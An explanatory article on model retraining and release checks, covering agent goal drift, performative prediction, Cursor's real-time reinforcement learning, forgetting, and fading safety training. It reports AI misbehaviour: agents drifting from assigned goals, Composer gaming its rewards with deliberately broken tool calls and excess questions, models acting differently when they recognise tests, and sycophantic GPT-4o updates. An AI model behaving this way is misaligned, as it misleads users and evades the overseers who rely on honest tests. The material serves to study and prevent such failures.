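Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, so length alone did not explain it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of behaviour in their context, but this explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

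In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time the goal was profit, and messages in the simulation pressed the agents to cut emissions instead. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

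All the handovers in that test used one GPT-4o mini run, so the exact ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere. But a new version brought in during a task can adopt its predecessor's drift if it inherits the transcript, even if it behaves well from a fresh start. Changing the instructions may not correct the drift either. When Menon and colleagues switched the stated goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

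*Persona drift* is a change in how a model presents itself, for example from a neutral assistant to a character with feelings and a past. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues found it within eight rounds of conversation in a 2024 experiment where LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one suggested cause, that the original instructions have less influence as other text accumulates.

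Drift within a conversation also depends on its subject. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. They tracked it in three models through conversations with simulated users, using 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

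The latest user message predicted a model's position relative to the assistant persona much better than it predicted the change in position from the previous reply. A single limit on the number of turns would therefore interrupt coding sessions that were going well, while still allowing an emotional conversation to drift before reaching the limit. In a separate test, models further from the assistant persona were more likely to answer harmful requests, although some alternative personas were harmless.

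Coding sessions can last far longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of up to 2,484 user turns each. To avoid affecting the original session, they copied its context at several points and asked the model questions in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. Another model scored how closely the answers matched the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3.

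In one long session tested on 23 models, the real context lowered the score by at least 0.3 points for 17 of them. Across all 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shortening sessions would do little about drift that begins so early. Newer models varied widely, with a drop of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

Coding tools often shorten a long context by replacing it with a summary, a process known as *compaction*. Over 169 compactions, the average drift changed by only 0.03 points, so compaction did not reset it. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the reminder stated outright that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which answers some of the questions.

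The practical importance of this drift is also uncertain. Naming a favourite language poses little danger, and in the 57-session comparison the average drift was positive under some scoring models and negative under others.

### What a reset cannot fix

An agent's files remain after its context is cleared. Many agents save notes to a memory file and read them at the start of the next session. An agent that has drifted may write down the wrong goal or record a mistaken conclusion as settled. Menon and colleagues passed on whole transcripts rather than notes, but their results give a reason to check memory files before an agent reads them in a new session.

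A reset also does not undo the agent's past actions. In the trading tests, agents often invested new money correctly after a change of goal but failed to sell the shares they had bought under the old one. A fresh agent would inherit those shares. So operators also have to restore the agent's environment, for example by returning a codebase to its last version that passed all tests. They can't unsend an email or recover a deleted file that has no backup.

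Resetting an agent hurts its performance on some tasks because it loses information it needs. Ding and colleagues tested three models at 25 points in coding work. The models filled in the details of their next command more accurately with context from the real session than with context from an unrelated one. This advantage almost vanished when the next command belonged to a different task, and it was statistically significant for only one model when missing or unreadable commands counted as failures.

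This loss can be added to the earlier calculation. If each reset costs k steps of repeated work, and a mistake ruins half a stretch on average, the cost per step is roughly

k/h + εh/2.

The best interval between resets is √(2k/ε), which has the same form as the formula for the best retraining interval. With ε = 0.001 and k = 5, the best reset interval is 100 steps. Resetting every 50 steps would raise the total loss by about 25 percent.

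In a conversation about suicide, the lost information may be what the model needs to respond safely. Someone might mention suicidal thoughts in one chat and ask an apparently harmless question in the next. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it aimed to make ChatGPT respond appropriately across separate chats, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for recognising risks that emerge gradually. A strict reset after every few turns would remove the earlier warning signs along with the drift.

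## When a model shapes the data it is next trained on

A system's actions affect its own inputs later in a run, and they can also affect the data developers use to train its successor. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as high risk, so the bank charges more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay. If the applicant then defaults, the next version learns that similar applicants are risky. Similarly, when a video site promotes the videos its model predicts people will watch, people watch them more. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. When a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

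A model can also change which outcomes a company records, as when a fraud detector blocks a payment and nobody learns whether it was genuine. In all these cases, the new training data partly reflects changes that the previous version caused, so retraining more often may not make the model more accurate.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Their central idea is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs that results from releasing a model with weights θ. Retraining then means choosing the weights that do best on the data produced under the previous version:

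θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t).

The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the model influences the data. For any two sets of weights,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single set of weights if

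ε < γ/β.

Here γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. If two released models differ by a distance r, their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεr. Moving the minimum by a distance s requires the slope to change by at least γs, so the two retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)r. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining shrinks the difference.

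The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with γ above zero). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Large neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle, though it still indicates which factors matter.

An example from Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, reduces the model to one number. Say that a site predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video. They would watch for 10 minutes without any promotion, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes because the site displays the video more prominently. With squared error, β and γ are both 1, and each retrained version predicts the average it has just observed:

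next θ = 10 + εθ.

| Version | Prediction, ε = 0.5 | Prediction, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 81.25 |
| 5 | 19.375 | 131.875 |

With ε = 0.5, each retraining halves the gap between the prediction and 20, the value at which the prediction matches the outcome it causes. With ε = 1.5, the predictions grow without limit, and retraining more often makes them grow faster. Real watch times would level off because viewers have limited time, but by then the prediction would depend mostly on how heavily the site had promoted the video.

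Retraining can also fail to settle when a model's predictions make themselves wrong. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Each version fits the previous round's data perfectly but is completely wrong on the next round, while a model that always predicted one half would have a quarter of the squared error.

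### A stable model can still be a bad one

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them. The bank's predicted default rates might match the actual rates exactly, so that its model would pass a release check on recent data, even though lower interest would have prevented many of the defaults.

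A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a forecaster who predicts biased coin tosses. Suppose a coin would land heads 60 percent of the time without a forecast, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points.

| Forecast | True chance of heads | Squared error |
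|---|---|---|
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| 75% (optimal) | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal forecast exaggerates, so it gets the probability wrong, but it lowers the overall error by making the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A video site could steer by narrowing its users' tastes until they were easy to predict, so an optimal forecast isn't necessarily good for the people it affects.

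The distinction between stable and optimal weights matters less when the model has little influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with a strongly convex loss, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε/γ, where ε measures how sensitive the data distribution is to the weights and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is.

### How often to retrain when the data react

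Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two ways of releasing a model that learns from one example at a time. *Greedy deployment* releases the model after every example, and *lazy deployment* collects a growing number of examples before each release. Greedy deployment did better when the model had little influence on the data, and lazy deployment when it had a lot. With strong influence, each greedy release changes the data before the model has learned much from it. In a credit-scoring simulation with ε = 100, far above the limit of about 0.01 up to which the guarantees hold, lazy deployment was still clearly better.

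People often react slowly to a new model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) shows that retraining doesn't have to wait for them to finish, though waiting can save some retraining. In the paper's one-variable example, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current prediction. Retraining every round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 2ε, so the process settles only if ε is below 1/2. Keeping each version in use until the outcome stops moving changes the factor to ε/(1 − ε), which is also below 1 exactly when ε is below 1/2.

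With ε = 0.4, the factors are 0.8 and 0.67, so cutting the distance to a tenth takes 11 retrainings without waiting and 6 with waiting. But each of those 6 comes after several rounds of waiting, so immediate retraining reaches that point sooner. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) offers a third option, a method for estimating where the data will settle without waiting for them to do so.

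The retraining interval also changes what people try to achieve. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, consider spammers who rewrite their emails once a week. If the spam filter stays the same for months, they write emails that get past the current version, but if it retrains every couple of hours, they do better to write emails that will get past the filter trained on those emails. Ride-sharing drivers have similarly logged off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares, then logged back on.

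Fast updating can still be the better choice. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, for one common classifier, both the company and the people it scores can do better when the company adapts faster than the people do. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people can change their inputs but not the outcome being predicted. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards without becoming more likely to repay.

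Most data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) assume that a fraction *a* of the data comes from an outside source that the model can't affect. Retraining then tolerates more influence from the model, because the condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − a)β). If half of the data come from outside, the limit on ε doubles. But if the outside source changes, the stable point moves, and the bound on the extra loss grows with the total distance it moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when outside change is mild and badly when it is unpredictable. In Lee and Zrnic's credit-scoring simulations, a larger outside share helped when the outside source stayed fixed and hurt when it jumped at random every round.

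Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when ε is large, if developers add a penalty for large predictions. In the video example with ε = 1.5, a penalty of 1 changes the update to

next θ = (10 + 1.5θ) / (1 + 1),

which converges to 20. This prediction is far too low, since people would actually watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes. The ranking of videos is right, however. One that people would watch for 5 minutes without promotion settles at 10, half as high.

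The ranking can be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. A video with a natural watch time of 8 minutes and an ε of 1.7 settles at 8/(2 − 1.7), or about 27 minutes, ahead of the better video at 20 minutes. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences, but then guarantees only that retraining settles, not that it ranks the videos by quality.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid most of these conditions by choosing at random among all the versions of the model so far, instead of using a single final one. If the updating method has low regret, this random choice is approximately stable, however the models affect the data.

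### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, applies very frequent retraining to a large language model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the method in March 2026. They train Composer, the company's coding model, by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The rewards come from users' reactions. Each cycle has five steps:

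1. Collect billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights).
2. Convert the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Calculate how the rewards should change the weights, and update them.
4. Run the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. Release it if the results are good.

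The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. For its earlier autocomplete model, Tab, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. Training on real sessions removes the distribution shift caused by simulating that person.

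Cursor keeps the cycle short mainly to keep the data *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Suppose one checkpoint asks too few questions, so users react well when it does ask. Training on those reactions makes the next checkpoint ask more. If Cursor kept using the old reactions after the model had begun to ask enough, the model would keep learning to ask more. Jackson and colleagues give this over-optimisation as one reason to avoid old data. Their other reason is that off-policy training is harder, and their rewards are already so noisy that they need large batches to make any progress.

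Developers can correct for old data by giving more weight to actions that the current model is more likely to take than the old model was. But if an action is now ten times as likely, each old example of it counts ten times, and a few examples can dominate the update.

Keeping the data perfectly fresh wastes computing capacity, though. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the engineer Dmytro Dzhulgakov explains that, in the simulated training of Composer 2, pausing until each batch of sessions had finished would have left half of the computing capacity idle. His team kept everything running and accepted slightly stale data, with a penalty of perhaps a few percent.

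Cursor compared checkpoints in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Without margins of error or starting rates, it is hard to say how much users would notice. The first two measures are also similar to the user reactions that determine the rewards, so they are better evidence that the training did what Cursor intended than that the code improved in other ways.

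The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before if they had written the same amount of code. The improvement was mostly that Tab showed them fewer unwanted suggestions.

### How Composer exploited its rewards

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

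In the first, Composer made broken tool calls on purpose. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so on a task Composer was likely to fail, a broken call avoided the negative reward that a real attempt would probably have received. Training therefore made broken calls more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping them as negative examples.

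The second case was harder to spot because Composer began to ask more clarifying questions, which is often useful when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, and it asked questions instead of making risky edits. The reward function never discouraged excessive questions, so the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the rate.

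Both exploits resemble the fraud detector's missing labels because Composer could affect which of its failures counted. Faster retraining would only have reinforced this behaviour sooner.

### Whether users expose bad behaviour

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, because the model can exploit any part of the system that turns reactions into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation produces a higher score, whereas cheating real users produces bad reactions because they want to get their work done, and each attempt helps reveal a flaw in the system.

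Cursor found unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on large numbers of synthetic tasks. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there that it wouldn't use in production. Training with live users removes that particular opportunity for reward hacking.

But the two exploits are weak evidence that users catch cheating on their own. Training reinforced both behaviours even with real users supplying the reactions, and engineers found the second by monitoring the editing rate. The argument also depends, as Jackson and colleagues state, on the reward capturing what users want.

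Users can't object to harm they don't see. For example, a programmer may keep an edit because it works, without noticing that it lets attackers into the company's database, and the people whose data leak had no part in the feedback. Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them, such as flattery, which was the fault in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. People who give up on a tool stop providing feedback. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case of this kind, in which an app's existing users appear to confirm its predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

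The short cycle makes delayed harm especially easy to miss. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If someone discovers a fault three weeks later, Cursor could have released about 100 more checkpoints by then. The company could follow a sample of edits for months to find such faults, but the results would arrive far too late to be on-policy. They would be more useful for testing new checkpoints or redesigning the reward.

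Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower anyway, because agents will work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. They also expect it to be clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

### Training on model-generated text

Language models can influence their successors without user feedback, because people publish the models' output and developers collect it as training data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that quality can deteriorate badly when each model trains on text from the one before, an effect called *model collapse*. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 phrases, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of not including it. A model trained on that sample may never produce the phrase, so later models cannot learn it.

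Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers can prevent collapse by keeping the original data and adding generated text to it. The collapse experiments had replaced the old data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call collapse a hypothetical scenario in their survey, published in a journal in 2025.

Hardt's 2026 paper calculates how much fresh human-written text is enough. If every round mixes a fixed share of fresh text with text from the latest model, the remaining error shrinks by that share each round. If developers also keep everything from earlier rounds, the error shrinks much more slowly. After t rounds it is roughly proportional to t^(−s), where s is the fresh share of each addition. The table gives the approximate number of rounds needed to cut the initial error to a tenth.

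| Fresh share of new text | Old text discarded | Old text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 100 |
| 10% | 22 | 10 billion |

These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would never change, so the calculation leaves out the sampling losses that cause collapse. It supports the view that some fresh text can outweigh a lot of generated text, but it can't show how much fresh text a real model needs.

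The calculation also treats the correct distribution as fixed, which makes keeping old text look safer than it is. If the world has changed since people wrote the original data, training on that data still protects a model against collapse but also teaches it outdated facts.

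## What a retrained model can lose, and how new versions are checked before release

A new version can be worse than the one it replaces, even when its training data are recent and correctly labelled. It may lose old skills, become harder to train, fail on cases its predecessor got right, or answer harmful requests its predecessor refused. These risks depend partly on where training starts.

### Three starting points

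A team can train a new version from scratch, starting from random weights. It can also continue training from the old weights on a mixture of old and new data, or fine-tune the old model with a short round of training on recent data alone.

| Method | Cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Highest, and the full price every time | New errors on individual cases |
| Continuing on old and new data | Lower | Gradual loss of the ability to learn; old data may teach outdated answers |
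| Fine-tuning on recent data | Usually lowest | Forgetting old skills and safety training |

In the TiC-LM experiments on web text, Li, Armandpour and colleagues continued training from old weights, with older pages mixed in, and matched the prediction error of models retrained from scratch with 2.6 times less computation. The best retraining interval grows with the square root of the cost of retraining. If computing were the card company's only retraining expense, the same saving would shorten its best interval from 10 days to about 6.

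*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, describes a compromise many organisations make. They retrain fully every month or year and make small updates in between when something urgent comes up. The full retraining also removes biases that may have built up over the small updates.

### Forgetting

Training on new data changes the weights that encode old skills, and the new data does not correct the model if it loses those skills. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. In a 2019 experiment, van de Ven and Tolias taught a network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. Without any protection against forgetting, its final accuracy across all ten digits was 19.9 percent, because it classified every image as one of the last two digits it had learned. A network that learned all ten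 together reached 97.9 percent.

Real data rarely change so completely from one month to the next. June payments, for example, would still include most kinds of fraud. But a fraud detector fine-tuned on them might lose its ability to detect a gift-card scam that appears only before Christmas, and a test on June payments wouldn't reveal the loss.

The usual protection is *replay*, mixing old examples into the new training data. But if concept drift has made some old examples misleading, such as January's one-dollar donations, the team has to relabel them or leave them out. Training from scratch doesn't solve the Christmas problem either if the training window covers only the last 90 days, because the data then contains no December payments.

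### Losing the ability to learn

Repeated training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, keeping its weights from one task to the next. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Each test covered only the task the network had just practised, so forgetting can't explain the decline.

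Many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer use them. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by continually resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to random values.

A model updated once a week would take 38 years to reach 2,000 updates. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, it would take about 14 months. The comparison is rough, since a new checkpoint usually changes a model much less than learning an unfamiliar task does.

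Even one round of continued training can leave a model somewhat less accurate than one trained from scratch. Ash and Adams (2020) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It reached about 74 percent accuracy on new images, compared with about 78 percent for a classifier trained on the whole dataset from the start.

### New errors on old cases

A new version can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Yan and colleagues (2021) call such failures *negative flips*. Suppose the old fraud detector catches 920 of 1,000 frauds in a test and the new one catches 940. The new one might have caught 70 frauds that the old one missed but missed 50 that the old one caught, in which case some fraudsters have a method that works again.

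Training from scratch tends to cause many negative flips, because different random starting weights lead to different mistakes even when the training data is identical. Yan and colleagues reduced these flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on cases the old one got right.

Commercial language models can change much more between versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version answered 84 percent of the questions correctly and the June version 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. It had not necessarily become worse at arithmetic, but software that relied on that instruction would still have worked less well.

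### Fine-tuning and safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Their tests with ordinary data are more relevant to routine retraining. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of mostly harmless instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to more than 30 percent of harmful requests, up from about 5 percent. For a small Llama 2 model, the rate rose from under 1 percent to about 16 percent.

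Later work suggests much of this damage is avoidable. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that poor training settings often caused it. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they cut unsafe responses from 16 percent to about 5 percent without making the models less useful. Averaging the weights over the course of training also helped.

Better settings may not help when the training examples show bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intention mattered as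 well as the code. All the training examples contained insecure code, so a few insecure examples among many secure ones may not have the same effect.

Developers can add safety examples to each round of fine-tuning. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred made Llama models much safer, though adding too many made them refuse harmless questions. A model that has already become misaligned is sometimes easy to repair. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned such a model on a few hundred harmless examples and largely reversed the kind of misalignment that Betley and colleagues had found.

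When a model is retrained often, small losses can add up across versions, which a single fine-tuning experiment can't show. Suppose a team accepts any version whose refusal rate is at most half a percentage point below its predecessor's. After 52 weekly releases, the rate could have fallen by 26 points even though every version passed the check. The team should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference.

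### The release check

A thorough release check for the card company's detector might go like this:

1. *Recent data.* Test the old and new versions on the same recent payments, none of which either version has trained on.
2. *A fixed regression set.* Test both versions on stored cases that must not go wrong, such as old scams and Christmas payments, and count the negative flips.
3. *Safety tests.* Look for unacceptable behaviour, such as blocking far more honest customers in one neighbourhood than in others, and compare the results with a fixed reference. For a language model, these tests would include harmful requests.
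4. *Limited release.* Run the new version in shadow, then let it decide a small share of payments.
5. *Full release, with a way back.* Keep the old version ready to run, and decide in advance which results would trigger a rollback (a return to the old version).

Testing on the newest labelled payments keeps them out of the training data, where they would also be the most useful. The team can add them after the test and retrain, but it then releases a version that it hasn't tested. The regression set also needs updating, because concept drift makes some of its answers out of date, and a model that still passes may be wrong.

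Shadow running measures accuracy much faster than a limited release does. Suppose a company handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the new version catches 90 percent of frauds instead of the old version's 95. That gap reaches two standard errors after about 150 frauds. In shadow, the new version scores every payment, so it processes that many frauds in under four hours. In a limited release covering 1 percent of payments, it needs 15 days. Either way, the company must then wait for labels. A limited release is still necessary because shadow running can't show how customers and fraudsters react to the new version's decisions.

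More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of failing a good version, 64 percent of good versions will fail at least one. The team can make each test harder to fail, but will then need more test cases to catch the same real faults.

The more often a team releases, the more often a faulty version will get through. Suppose 2 percent of new versions have a serious fault and the check catches 90 percent of those. A team that releases weekly will let one through about every ten years, and a team that releases daily about every 16 months. Both teams spend the same total time running faulty versions, since the daily team replaces each one after a day instead of a week. But this holds only if the next version doesn't have the same fault, and a mistake in the labels or the reward will usually affect every version until someone notices it.

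### How a faulty GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release check that failed. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

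In the year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, the company fine-tuned a pretrained model on ideal responses and then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and being liked by users. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

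| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

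The testers' impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked the answers. If people enjoy flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also do better in the trial.

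The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for at most about five days, but the rollback couldn't undo the effects of any advice users had already followed. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

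OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, and let behaviour problems block a release even when other results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. These changes address the fault, but most would slow the release check.

### When checks take longer than the operating window

If a release check takes three weeks, a team that retrains every day must release versions that are either not fully checked or already three weeks old. If its testers can handle only one version at a time, they can approve about 17 a year, so the operating window can't be shorter than three weeks. (Slow retraining creates the same kind of queue.) With enough staff and computers, the team could check 21 versions in parallel and release one every day, but each would still be three weeks old when released.

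With weekly releases and a latency of three days, the card company's newest labelled payment is at most 40 days older than the payment being scored. A latency of three weeks would raise that maximum to 58 days, and switching to daily releases would then reduce it only to 52. A team with slow checks therefore gains more from speeding them up than from retraining more often.

Cursor can test every checkpoint within its five-hour cycle because the tests are automated. Tests that require people to talk to a model for days can't be repeated for several new versions a day. A team could run quick automated tests on every version and the slow tests only on an occasional reference version, repeating the slow tests early if the current version differed too much from the reference.

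The team would then need a way to measure how much a version has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two kinds of measure for a related legal question, when a modified model should count as a new one. Testers can compare the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. With less work, they can estimate the change in behaviour from the type of fine-tuning and the amount of data and computation it used. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't say how much change should make a model new, which they regard as a question of law and policy.

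### Evaluations that expire

Incremental updating leaves no fixed version for a release check to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that today's evaluations depend on developers freezing a model before testing it, so that people use the same model that was tested. If the model's weights keep changing during use, the test results gradually stop applying to it.

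The argument uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Over the next six months, its behaviour could change in three ways:

- Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to give in when people object.
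- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test, and behaves more cautiously when it meets them.

All of this can happen without anyone attacking the model. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them without becoming safer. Developers would also find the damage hard to reverse, because although they can delete a harmful document from a model's memory files, they have no reliable way to remove a harmful habit from its weights.

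The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers no measurements and notes that the leading models don't yet learn this way. The fine-tuning experiments support its premise that further training can overwrite safety training. The GPT-4o update supports its premise that rewarding user satisfaction can make a model too agreeable, though OpenAI made that change in a separate training run, not during use.

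A frozen model's accuracy can fall as the world changes, so an evaluation of it may not stay valid until the next update. If a model learns during use, its test results also go out of date because the model itself changes. Replacing frozen models often avoids this second problem, which is an advantage over updating one model continuously.

The proposed responses include automatic re-evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state, detailed logs of what it has learned, and separate safety components that would stay fixed while the rest of the model learns. Developers might also monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and check that they survive each update, but the tools for this are not ready. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear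 soon, so a team would have to measure the change after each update.

### Rules for medical devices in the United States

Regulators have a similar problem, because they traditionally approve a product at one point in time and expect it to stay much the same. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so frequent retraining could require frequent submissions.

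In 2022, Congress authorised an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and can then make them without a new submission if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the planned changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their impact. According to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025), the methods cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

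For example, the maker of a model that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it every three months on new scans from the same types of scanner. The company might promise to release a new version only if that version finds at least 92 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set. The FDA would approve the retraining process and the release check without seeing the later versions. The company would probably need a new submission to make the model detect a different disease.

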